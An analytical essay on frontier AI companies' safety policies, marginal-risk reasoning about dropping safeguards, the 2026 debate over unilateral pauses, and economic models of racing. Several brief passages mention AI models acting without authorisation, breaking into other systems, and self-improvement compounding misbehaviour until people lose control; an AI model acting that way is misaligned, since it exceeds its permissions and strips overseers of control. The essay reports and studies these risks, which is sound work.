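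OpenAI was more cautious that summer than the clause requires. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It did not make either step depend on what rivals did.

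### Google DeepMind and Meta

In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and warned that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless they are widely used. It recommended the framework's protocols to the industry as a whole and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

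This is plausible for some safeguards. Expensive protection against theft does less good if the thief can steal an equally capable model from another company. But "might depend" leaves open how many companies must act, how similar their protection must be and who checks. Google DeepMind has revised the framework twice since then, so the statement is better evidence of how the company reasoned in 2025 than of what it would do now. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* appears to be 3.1, published in April 2026. Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security standard, but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

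Under its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta used to set its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Meta would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. On a literal reading, if a rival had already released a model that could help with a weapon, an equally helpful model from Meta would not uniquely enable anything. It would therefore fall below the threshold, and the commitment to stop would not apply.

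Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* tests instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. If so, Meta would develop or deploy it once safeguards are in place and validated. Two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack, so a rival's release no longer automatically excuses Meta. Meta therefore moved away from comparing itself with rivals at about the time Anthropic moved towards doing so.

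### How small additions leave a large risk unowned

All these clauses rely in some way on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what already exists. Counting only this added danger is reasonable, because withholding a model that only repeats what is in every chemistry textbook protects nobody. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the added risk for existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, and stating it as an absolute amount, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. But it also points out that nobody has settled what belongs in the baseline, including whether rivals' present and future models do.

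Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A, B, C and D each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and that each is deciding whether to drop an expensive safeguard. If all four keep their safeguards, attackers get no useful help. Each unprotected model gives attackers an 80 percent chance of getting help, and if they fail with one, they try the next with the same chance of success. If attackers were certain to get help, there would be a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year.

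With *n* unprotected models, the chance that attackers get help is 1 − 0.2ⁿ.

| Unprotected models | Chance of getting help | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 96% | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 9,920 | 320 |
| 4 | 99.84% | 9,984 | 64 |

D expects the other three to drop their safeguards and takes this as given. It calculates that dropping its own would add 64 deaths to 9,920, an increase of less than 1 percent, and does so. A, B and C each make the same calculation about the other three and drop theirs too. The result is 9,984 expected deaths a year, but the four companies' estimates of what they added total only 256, which leaves 9,728 that no company counted.

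All four companies did the arithmetic correctly, and compute doesn't affect the result, since A, with half the compute, gets the same 64 as D. The result depends on what each company expects the others to do. If D expected them to keep their safeguards, it would calculate that dropping its own would add 8,000 deaths, and would presumably keep it. The others would reason the same way, and nobody would die. Either expectation comes true if all four hold it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of the harmful case, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A textbook is different, because its publisher doesn't decide what to print by guessing what AI companies will release.

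One response is to count only what rivals have already done, as OpenAI's first condition requires. The first company to drop its safeguard is then answerable for 8,000 deaths, the second for 1,600, and so on, and the figures add up to the total. This makes the decline harder to start, but once three companies have dropped their safeguards, the fourth is answerable for only 64 deaths.

Another way is to leave rivals out of the baseline, as Anthropic did in 2023. Each of the four companies is then answerable for 8,000, which adds up to 32,000, more than three times the real total. That would be a bad way to divide compensation after an attack. It works well as a test of whether to keep a safeguard, because the figures don't have to add up to the real total for that purpose, and all four companies would keep their safeguards.

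### When a safeguard changes nothing

A developer can object that this would make it pay for a useless safeguard. Suppose D has already released an open-weight model that is just as capable and refuses nothing. Anyone who wants help with a weapon can download it, so C's safeguard no longer prevents any attack. The safeguard still takes money and staff time, and it sometimes turns away a legitimate biologist. Safeguards can also use a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If a safeguard saves nobody, C would do better to spend the money on vaccines or detecting outbreaks.

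If the facts are as C describes them, that seems right, and it would be odd for a policy to forbid it. But the facts usually support C's argument less well. Open-weight models still lag on cybersecurity and the largest are hard to run, so a safeguard on a better or more accessible model may still stop someone. Even in the example, where three unprotected models are already available, a safeguard on the fourth saves 64 people a year. Whether that justifies the safeguard depends on its cost, so it isn't enough for a company to note that 64 is small next to 9,920.

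The objection also holds only for misuse, where one model can substitute for another. OpenAI's monitoring is partly meant to catch its own models gaining unauthorised access to other systems. If a rival's model breaks into a hospital's computers, an OpenAI model that breaks into a bank's is no less harmful. Each careless developer adds a separate danger of this kind, so D's carelessness doesn't excuse C's. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction explicitly, though its second condition should lead to the same answer.

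C's decision also changes the baseline for the other developers. If C drops its safeguard because D has none, A and B can point to two unprotected models instead of one. An accurate estimate of C's marginal risk would have to include the chance that A and B drop their safeguards too, which is much harder to calculate than the effect of C's own model.

### Whether disclosure is enough

The companies mainly respond to this problem by promising to be open about it. Anthropic has the most detailed rules. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its assessment and what benefits it sees in continuing. It must also report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the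 argument that it adds little risk played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's safety policy, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

These duties partly answer the objection. If all four developers in the example published such reports, each would have to admit that the industry was causing nearly 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a government could see that no company was dealing with them. A board that has to endorse the argument may also examine it more closely than a product team would.

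But the reports would not require any of the four to reduce the total. Anthropic decides whether the industry-wide risk is high enough for the extra duties to apply. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for it. A candid report could even make matters worse. If it says that Anthropic is going ahead because others are, a rival could use Anthropic's decision as a reason to go ahead too.

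Disclosure therefore helps mainly if it leads someone to impose binding duties. Anthropic openly relied on that hope in its 2025 footnote, which included a promise to lobby the US government. Nine months later, it cited slow government action as one of its reasons for promising less. Until governments do more, a minimum level of protection seems more useful than an explanation, and OpenAI's fourth condition is a weak version of such a minimum. It would be stronger if it didn't depend on what the least careful rival does. For instance, a company could promise to keep any safeguard whose removal would be seriously dangerous if no other developer had a comparable model.

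## The dispute over one company stopping alone

Anthropic assumes in its written policy that if a careful company stopped by itself, it would only hand the lead to careless ones. People argued publicly about this assumption in 2026, first over a statement by Anthropic and then over an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most of them would welcome a pause that every developer joined, but they disagree about what a single developer should do when there is no such pause.

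### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic had not reached that point, but its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May. The company warned that if models built their successors, the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could grow from one generation to the next until people lost control. It thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

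Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to happen, several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. Someone would also have to decide what starts and ends the pause. Anthropic expects a strong temptation to cheat, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Arms treaties show that countries can verify such agreements, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

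One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who is in front without starting a wider public deliberation. Anthropic argues only that a rival would take the lead, which is a narrower claim than replaceability, the idea that rivals would do everything it had been doing. It also assumes that the pause would not start the deliberation, an assumption its critics dispute.

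The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to headlines that presented the statement as a call for a pause. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he argues that the company wants to talk about an option it will probably never take while using the "least cautious actors" as its reason to rush ahead. He says the statement required no sacrifice from Anthropic and was perfectly timed for its stock market listing. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidentially for the listing on the Monday of the same week, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

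Marcus is right that the statement required nothing of Anthropic in June, because nobody could yet meet its conditions. The timing is weaker evidence, because a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true. The statement did come a little closer to a commitment than Anthropic had before, although "We expect that we would" still isn't one. In March, protesters had asked the main companies to promise to stop if every other AI company agreed to do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, while Anthropic had shown interest without explicitly committing.

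### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander argues against people who want careful companies to stop without waiting for the others. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Under it, SURA makes three demands of those who take alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) seriously. Companies must stop. Employees must quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Each demand applies whether or not rivals carry on, and Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

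Alexander divides the alternatives into Plan A, which is any plan that works towards a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. Plan A is his first choice. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of Plan C (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the careful companies race ahead to build as long a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then use their lead to make one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

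According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C. Public alarm, informed politicians and ways to verify a pause all help Plan A, but Plan C requires the leading companies to be full of people who care about alignment. If those companies stop and those people quit while the race continues, the most careful people will be absent when their decisions would matter most.

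The trade-off is easier to see with symbols. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause and *a* the chance that things go well if there is one. If there is no pause, let *c* be the chance that things go well when the careful companies have kept going, and *d* the chance when they have stopped. If stopping raises the chance of a global pause by *g*, it is worth doing when

*g* × (*a* − *d*) > (1 − *p*) × (*c* − *d*)

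The case for one company stopping alone depends on whether the benefit of making a global pause more likely outweighs the harm done if no pause comes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a pause is 10 percent if the company continues, and that the chance of a good outcome with a pause is 95 percent. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent if the company continues and 60 percent if it stops. Stopping then has to raise the chance of a pause by about 26 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect from one company. If alignment is nearly hopeless during a race, so that the chances without a pause are 20 and 10 percent instead, about 11 points would be enough.

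Alexander is more hopeful. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 percent and gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Much of the dispute about stopping therefore comes from different views of how hard alignment is.

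Plan C also helps only a developer that has a lead. If D is a year behind A, D won't be the first to build a dangerous AI and so won't have the remaining months to make it safe, however careful its staff are. If D stopped, it would not hand the lead to anyone. D might still do some good by staying in business, for instance by publishing safety research, but that is a different and weaker argument than Alexander's.

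Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that racing serves bad developers as well as good ones. He considers Plan C almost identical in practice to an openly domineering American version of the same idea. The argument for both is that AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we must build it first. Everyone in the race can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

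Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander still prefers a mutual pause, and his second choice is a pause among the careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender, just as he wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers other comparisons, including a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its rival's.

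Pace's comparison seems closer in one important way, because a careful company could lose control of its AI by accident, whereas a nuclear missile does nothing until somebody launches it. However, calling the product a doomsday device assumes it will probably cause a disaster, and Alexander thinks a well-run Plan C would probably avoid one.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving replied on 3 November, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with its competitors, and offers to adapt the definition with them later. It moves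 the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

This means the company gives up much less by stopping. It keeps its income and most of its people, and loses mainly time. In the example above, if the chance of a good outcome without a global pause falls only from 70 to 68 percent, the company needs to raise the chance of a global pause by about 7 percentage points instead of 26.

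However, a temporary pause may also persuade fewer people. A rival that wants to win the race can wait out the pause and gain a few months, but one that would prefer everyone to slow down has more reason to join, because it knows the pause will end if it doesn't. Irving's plan therefore depends on some rivals preferring a general slowdown.

Irving also disputes that it is easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to pause alone. A conditional commitment requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and he doubts that companies tend to do so. Anthropic's own list of unsolved problems, which includes how to verify a pause and who decides when it ends, supports him. His plan doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty, since a company that pauses alone must eventually judge whether enough rivals have followed. But at least one company has already stopped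 training while that question is open, whereas all of them continue under a conditional commitment.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, recommends a similar sequence for a country. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate one. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. Even then, it would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

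### The moral objection

Mowshowitz's main objection is moral. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue, and that "someone else would do it anyway" isn't such a reason. He doesn't think moral rules are absolute, and he accepts that weighing harms against benefits might sometimes justify continuing. But he wants people who continue to admit that they are doing something that would normally be wrong.

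He agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that much of the hope therefore lies in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but a single person or group doesn't have to. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee followed SURA completely. He is less sure that it would suffer if a few more people stopped or quit, and he expects that reasonable versions of SURA might help both plans.

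If Mowshowitz is right, replaceability can't by itself excuse D, even if A would build the same model a month later. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept a version of the same rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", and he doesn't make this promise conditional on what rivals do.

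The disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about whether anyone can build the technology safely, and about how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. Mowshowitz complains in his reply to the essay that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be built safely, or why he would notice if that belief became false. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic's quick biology tests had already failed to give a clear answer, and a company with results like those could go on believing for a long time that its models were safe. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether a pause by every relevant party would be desirable, which would show how much of Amodei's objection is about China.

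### Would anyone follow?

For everyone who weighs the consequences, the main factual question is how other developers would respond if one company stopped. No frontier developer seems to have stopped completely, so the evidence is indirect.

The evidence on whether rivals would follow a company that paused alone is mixed. The Future of Life Institute said in a June statement that its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause on giant AI experiments, "was not heeded". But that letter asked everyone to stop together, and no company went first. OpenAI's two-week pause of some training in August 2026 was a better test. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said days earlier that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic may have paused some training soon afterwards,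 since a September commentary by claudenews mentions such a pause. The commentary links that pause to models that had acted without authorisation, so the two companies may have been reacting to similar incidents rather than to each other.

Amodei offers evidence that rivals copy good practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says neither company has delivered all the access it promised. Admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause.

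It is also unclear how much a company would lose if nobody followed. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A company that paused for three months could thus lose its lead over American rivals, but would probably stay ahead of Chinese developers. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who is very critical of Anthropic, notes that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei thought the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Yet in December an Anthropic model again had the highest score on Raschka's list. This shows only that a company can recover a lead lost by delaying a release, since Anthropic had not delayed its research.

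Staff could make one company's pause either more or less likely to spread to its rivals. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI, 199 from Google and its lab DeepMind, and a substantial number from Meta, with SpaceX notably absent. A company that paused would therefore have sympathisers inside most of its rivals. But the signers wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they did not ask their own employers to go first.

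*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues the opposite. The researchers who make models more capable have high status and know their company's secrets, and they could considerably speed up a rival that hadn't paused if they moved there. Irving's plan to give them other work would only partly solve this, because some may not want to work on products. But Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Its head of safety systems and its head of ethics had already left. A pause could keep safety researchers while driving away others.

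The evidence about governments is the weakest. Amodei points to a White House accord that recommended outside evaluators across the industry, and to a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. These show that governments can act on AI safety, but not that a pause by one company would lead to a treaty. OpenAI partially paused in August, shortly before the White House announced the hotline in September, but the timing doesn't show that the pause led to the hotline, and a hotline is far from an agreement to slow down.

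Neither side has established its premise. This uncertainty seems to favour a limited trial over a permanent stop or none at all, because the company loses little if nobody follows, and a trial is the only way to get direct evidence.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* says the delay could run beyond January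 if the safety work falls short.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day rule as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

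Unlike the offer in June, these steps don't depend on what rivals do, which partly answers Marcus. But they fall well short of the pause Irving describes. Anthropic is still doing capabilities research, and it hasn't offered to extend the delay if others join.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
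| 14-day rule, if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period of rapid AI progress | about 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months before the same two milestones |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low and describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. A six-week delay gains less than a week, probably mainly because research continues, so the run that starts in January will benefit from what Anthropic learns in the meantime. The chips reserved for the run can presumably do other work too. The 14-day rule gains more because it applies again to each new frontier model.

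By June, the programmer Jeremy Howard had already proposed a stricter rule, under which the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research at all, while everyone else should have access to it (Willison, 2026). Howard didn't want to slow AI down himself, but thought that companies that claimed to want a slowdown should accept the rule. The rule would put the duty on whoever leads in capability, whatever their share of compute. It would also stop working as soon as a rival took the lead, unless that rival adopted it too.

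Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But the blogger believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

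In June Anthropic said it would respond only to a slowdown it could verify. A rival with the same policy would have no reason to follow Anthropic's delay.

No rival appears to have announced a matching delay in the first days of December. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asking other frontier developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the statement contains no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. The statement appeared too soon to be an obvious reply to the essay, although OpenAI could have read about the delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier.

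This is a poor test of whether rivals would follow a real pause, because Anthropic asked them to support legislation rather than stop training. Anthropic could improve the next test with little extra effort by having its outside evaluators, who already work inside the company, confirm when pretraining began and whether the 14-day rule was kept. Rivals would then at least know what they were being asked to match.

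## Economic models of racing and restraint

Economists have not been able to observe a frontier developer stopping completely, but they have modeled what companies would do if they cared only about their own profits. These models can't settle what D ought to do, but they show how strong D's reasons to race are and where those reasons come from.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed model for this question. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers chooses a research share, the fraction of its compute spent on making models more capable. Raising this share gets the developer to the end of the period sooner. Another 5 percent of its compute goes to safety research, and the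 remainder serves customers.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business. The danger grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up, which takes time. In the calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay also adds risk, because people spend more months living with dangerous models. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely.

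Each developer tries to maximise

payoff = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*)

Here *H* is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe across all developers over the whole period, so e^(−*H*) is the chance of no catastrophe. *T* is the month in which the developer reaches the end of the period, and *r* is the monthly rate at which later profits are discounted. Π is a prize for commercial leadership, *p* is the developer's chance of winning it, and *B* is what its business is worth without it. Each month of head start multiplies the developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much winning depends on arriving early.

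Gan then defines *V*, the value of a month, as the fall in cumulative hazard when the whole industry arrives one month later. If *V* is 1 percent, a month's delay lowers *H* by 0.01. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for everybody, a month's delay costs each developer *r* and leaves its chance of the prize unchanged, because its rivals arrive later too. The developers would therefore agree to the month if

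*V* ≥ *r*

A developer that decides alone faces a different calculation:

1. Its delay reduces only the hazard from its own research, so *H* falls by *V*/*N*.
2. Arriving a month later costs it *r*, as before.
3. It also loses some of its chance of the prize. If all the developers are level, this costs it κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's part of the industry's total value.

It accepts the month if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

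*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 percent, about 33 times as much. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 7.5 from the contest for the prize, and 0.5 from the hazard externality, which is the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores.

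### What the race costs, and on what assumptions

In the calibration, *V* is high when developers race and falls as they slow down. They keep slowing down until *V* is too low for another month of delay to be worth it to them.

| Scenario with three developers | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
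| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that every developer's compute doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. After 69 months, a developer would have about 2,900 times its starting compute, so a research share of 0.06 percent, which looks like a complete stop, would be more than all the compute it had at the start. If chip purchases slowed along with research, the figures would be quite different.

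The contest and the hazard externality strengthen each other, and neither force alone produces anything like the full race. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard its own research added, they would use 3.1 percent of their compute for research, and the risk would be 33 percent. Gan finds that both forces would disappear if every developer published its capability findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead and each would bear the whole industry's hazard. Real releases come late and leave some research private, and foreign rivals read them too, so this ideal case is only a weak argument for today's open-weight models.

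All these inputs are illustrative, as Gan says. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing developers use half their compute for research and then chose κ to produce that share. The 7.5 percent from the contest is therefore what the prize would have to supply if developers raced that hard, and it isn't evidence that they do.

Gan also recalculates the results for a full-speed risk of 25 percent. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by 1.7 percent, still about seven times the reduction needed under a common rule. A common rule cuts the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. The prize explains 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 percent in the baseline, when averaged over the two orders of removing the forces. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent,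 discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers past a 50 percent research share. The conclusion that developers race faster than they would jointly choose is therefore more robust than any claim about how much of the speed comes from the prize.

### When one developer holds back

If one of the three developers limits research to 0.06 percent of its compute, as under the common rule, and the other two choose their own shares, Gan calculates that those two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve, which seems low for a third of the industry, but much of the shortfall comes from measuring the reduction in probabilities.

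When a catastrophe is already likely, each additional source of danger adds less risk because it partly duplicates the others. With Gan's numbers, one racing developer would create a 37 percent chance of catastrophe, two would create a 60 percent chance, and three a 75 percent chance. If the three then stopped one at a time, the first to stop would lower the risk by 15 percentage points, the second by 23, and the last by 37, although each had done the same thing. Similarly, in the biological weapon example, the fourth unprotected model seemed to add only 64 deaths.

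Cumulative hazard doesn't have this problem, because the developers' contributions add up. Converting Gan's probabilities gives a hazard of 1.39 when all three race, 0.84 when one holds back and 0.06 under a common rule. On this scale, the developer that holds back achieves 41 percent of the common rule's gain. About 33 of those points come from its own research and the rest from its rivals slowing down. The probability, 57 percent when one developer holds back, is the right measure of the remaining danger, which is still enormous. Hazard is a better measure of whether a developer has done its part, because the credit for its restraint doesn't shrink when others are reckless.

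But restraint lowers the developer's own payoff. By Gan's formulas, it finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. If its business without the prize is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, its expected payoff falls from about 0.48 to 0.38, while each rival's roughly doubles, to 1.0. Under a common rule, each of the three would get about 1.6. A company that cares only about profit therefore has good reason to want a common rule but no reason to slow down alone. It would also break a voluntary pledge to keep to the common share, because it could gain by speeding up again.

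The claim that others will carry on whatever D does is partly true in this model. The rivals keep racing, but they do a little less, whereas replaceability requires them to do more. With one competitor far behind, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of the prize and less to gain from another month's lead. This result depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. After a slight slowdown by one developer, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and speed up if it is worth less. The dividing line is three times *B* with three developers, which is also Gan's baseline, and eight times *B* with four. Gan also gives each developer its own compute, so a rival can't rent the chips that a restrained developer leaves idle, as real rivals sometimes can.

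More safety work lowers the risk even if nobody slows down, but developers offset part of the gain by racing harder. Gan's main model holds safety effort fixed and leaves the allocation of compute to safety research to a separate paper, but Gan also tests what happens if every developer has to devote more compute to it. Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 67.5 percent, and raising it to 25 percent lowers the risk to 53.6 percent. Developers race harder because safer research makes delay less valuable. At a safety share of 25 percent, they put all their remaining compute into research and none into serving customers. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which requires safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race. Still, in these figures, a fivefold increase in everyone's safety work lowers the risk slightly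 more than one developer stopping almost completely.

### A large share and a small one

Gan's developers are all equal, but the condition is easy to extend to A, B, C and D. The figures that follow are an extension and not Gan's own. Let *w* be a developer's share of compute, and suppose that it creates the same share of the hazard. If it delays by a month, *H* falls by *wV*. Leaving out the prize, the month costs it *r*, so it accepts if

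*V* ≥ *r*/*w*

With equal shares, *w* is 1/*N* and the condition becomes *V* ≥ *Nr*, as in Gan's model without a prize. With unequal shares and the same discount rate of 0.25 percent, the results differ widely.

| Developer | Share of compute and hazard | Smallest *V* at which it would delay alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5% a month |
| B | 30% | 0.8% a month |
| C | 15% | 1.7% a month |
| D | 5% | 5% a month |

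If *V* is 1 percent, A and B slow down out of self-interest while C and D keep going. The prize widens the gap between the developers. If each developer's chance of winning matches its share and Gan's other values stay the same, *V* must be about 5 percent before A slows down and about 24 percent before D does. *V* stays far below 24 percent in Gan's baseline, so D would race as fast as it could.

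This explains why the small-share argument appeals to D, but it doesn't show that D is right. Suppose the four companies are worth $1 trillion together and each company's value is proportional to its compute, which makes D worth $50 billion. With *V* at 1 percent, a month's delay costs D 0.25 percent of its value, or $125 million. The delay lowers everyone's cumulative hazard by 0.05 percent, which is worth $25 million to D and $500 million to the four companies together. D turns down a delay worth four times its cost because $475 million of the benefit goes to the other companies.

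A month's delay costs A $1.25 billion and brings the four companies $5 billion in total. Both figures are ten times those for D, so the delay is equally worthwhile at both companies. But A owns half of what the delay protects, so it receives $2.5 billion of the benefit, whereas D owns only a twentieth. D's smaller share gives it a weaker motive to delay, which is more a reason for others to regulate D than an excuse for D to do less.

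D could be worth more than its compute suggests. If it were worth $250 billion, the month would cost it $625 million, more than the $500 million the four companies would gain, and they would do better to let D continue. But this calculation counts only the companies' own money. Gan likewise leaves out losses to everyone else, which would be nearly all of the losses in a real catastrophe.

The extension also assumes that each developer's hazard depends on its compute. Gan considers a version in which each developer's hazard is fixed at a third of the original three-developer total, even if a fourth joins. D would then contribute as much to the danger as A, and its arrival would raise the total hazard by a third if everyone kept the same research share. D's motive to delay would also be as strong as A's, since without the prize both would delay if *V* were at least 0.75 percent.

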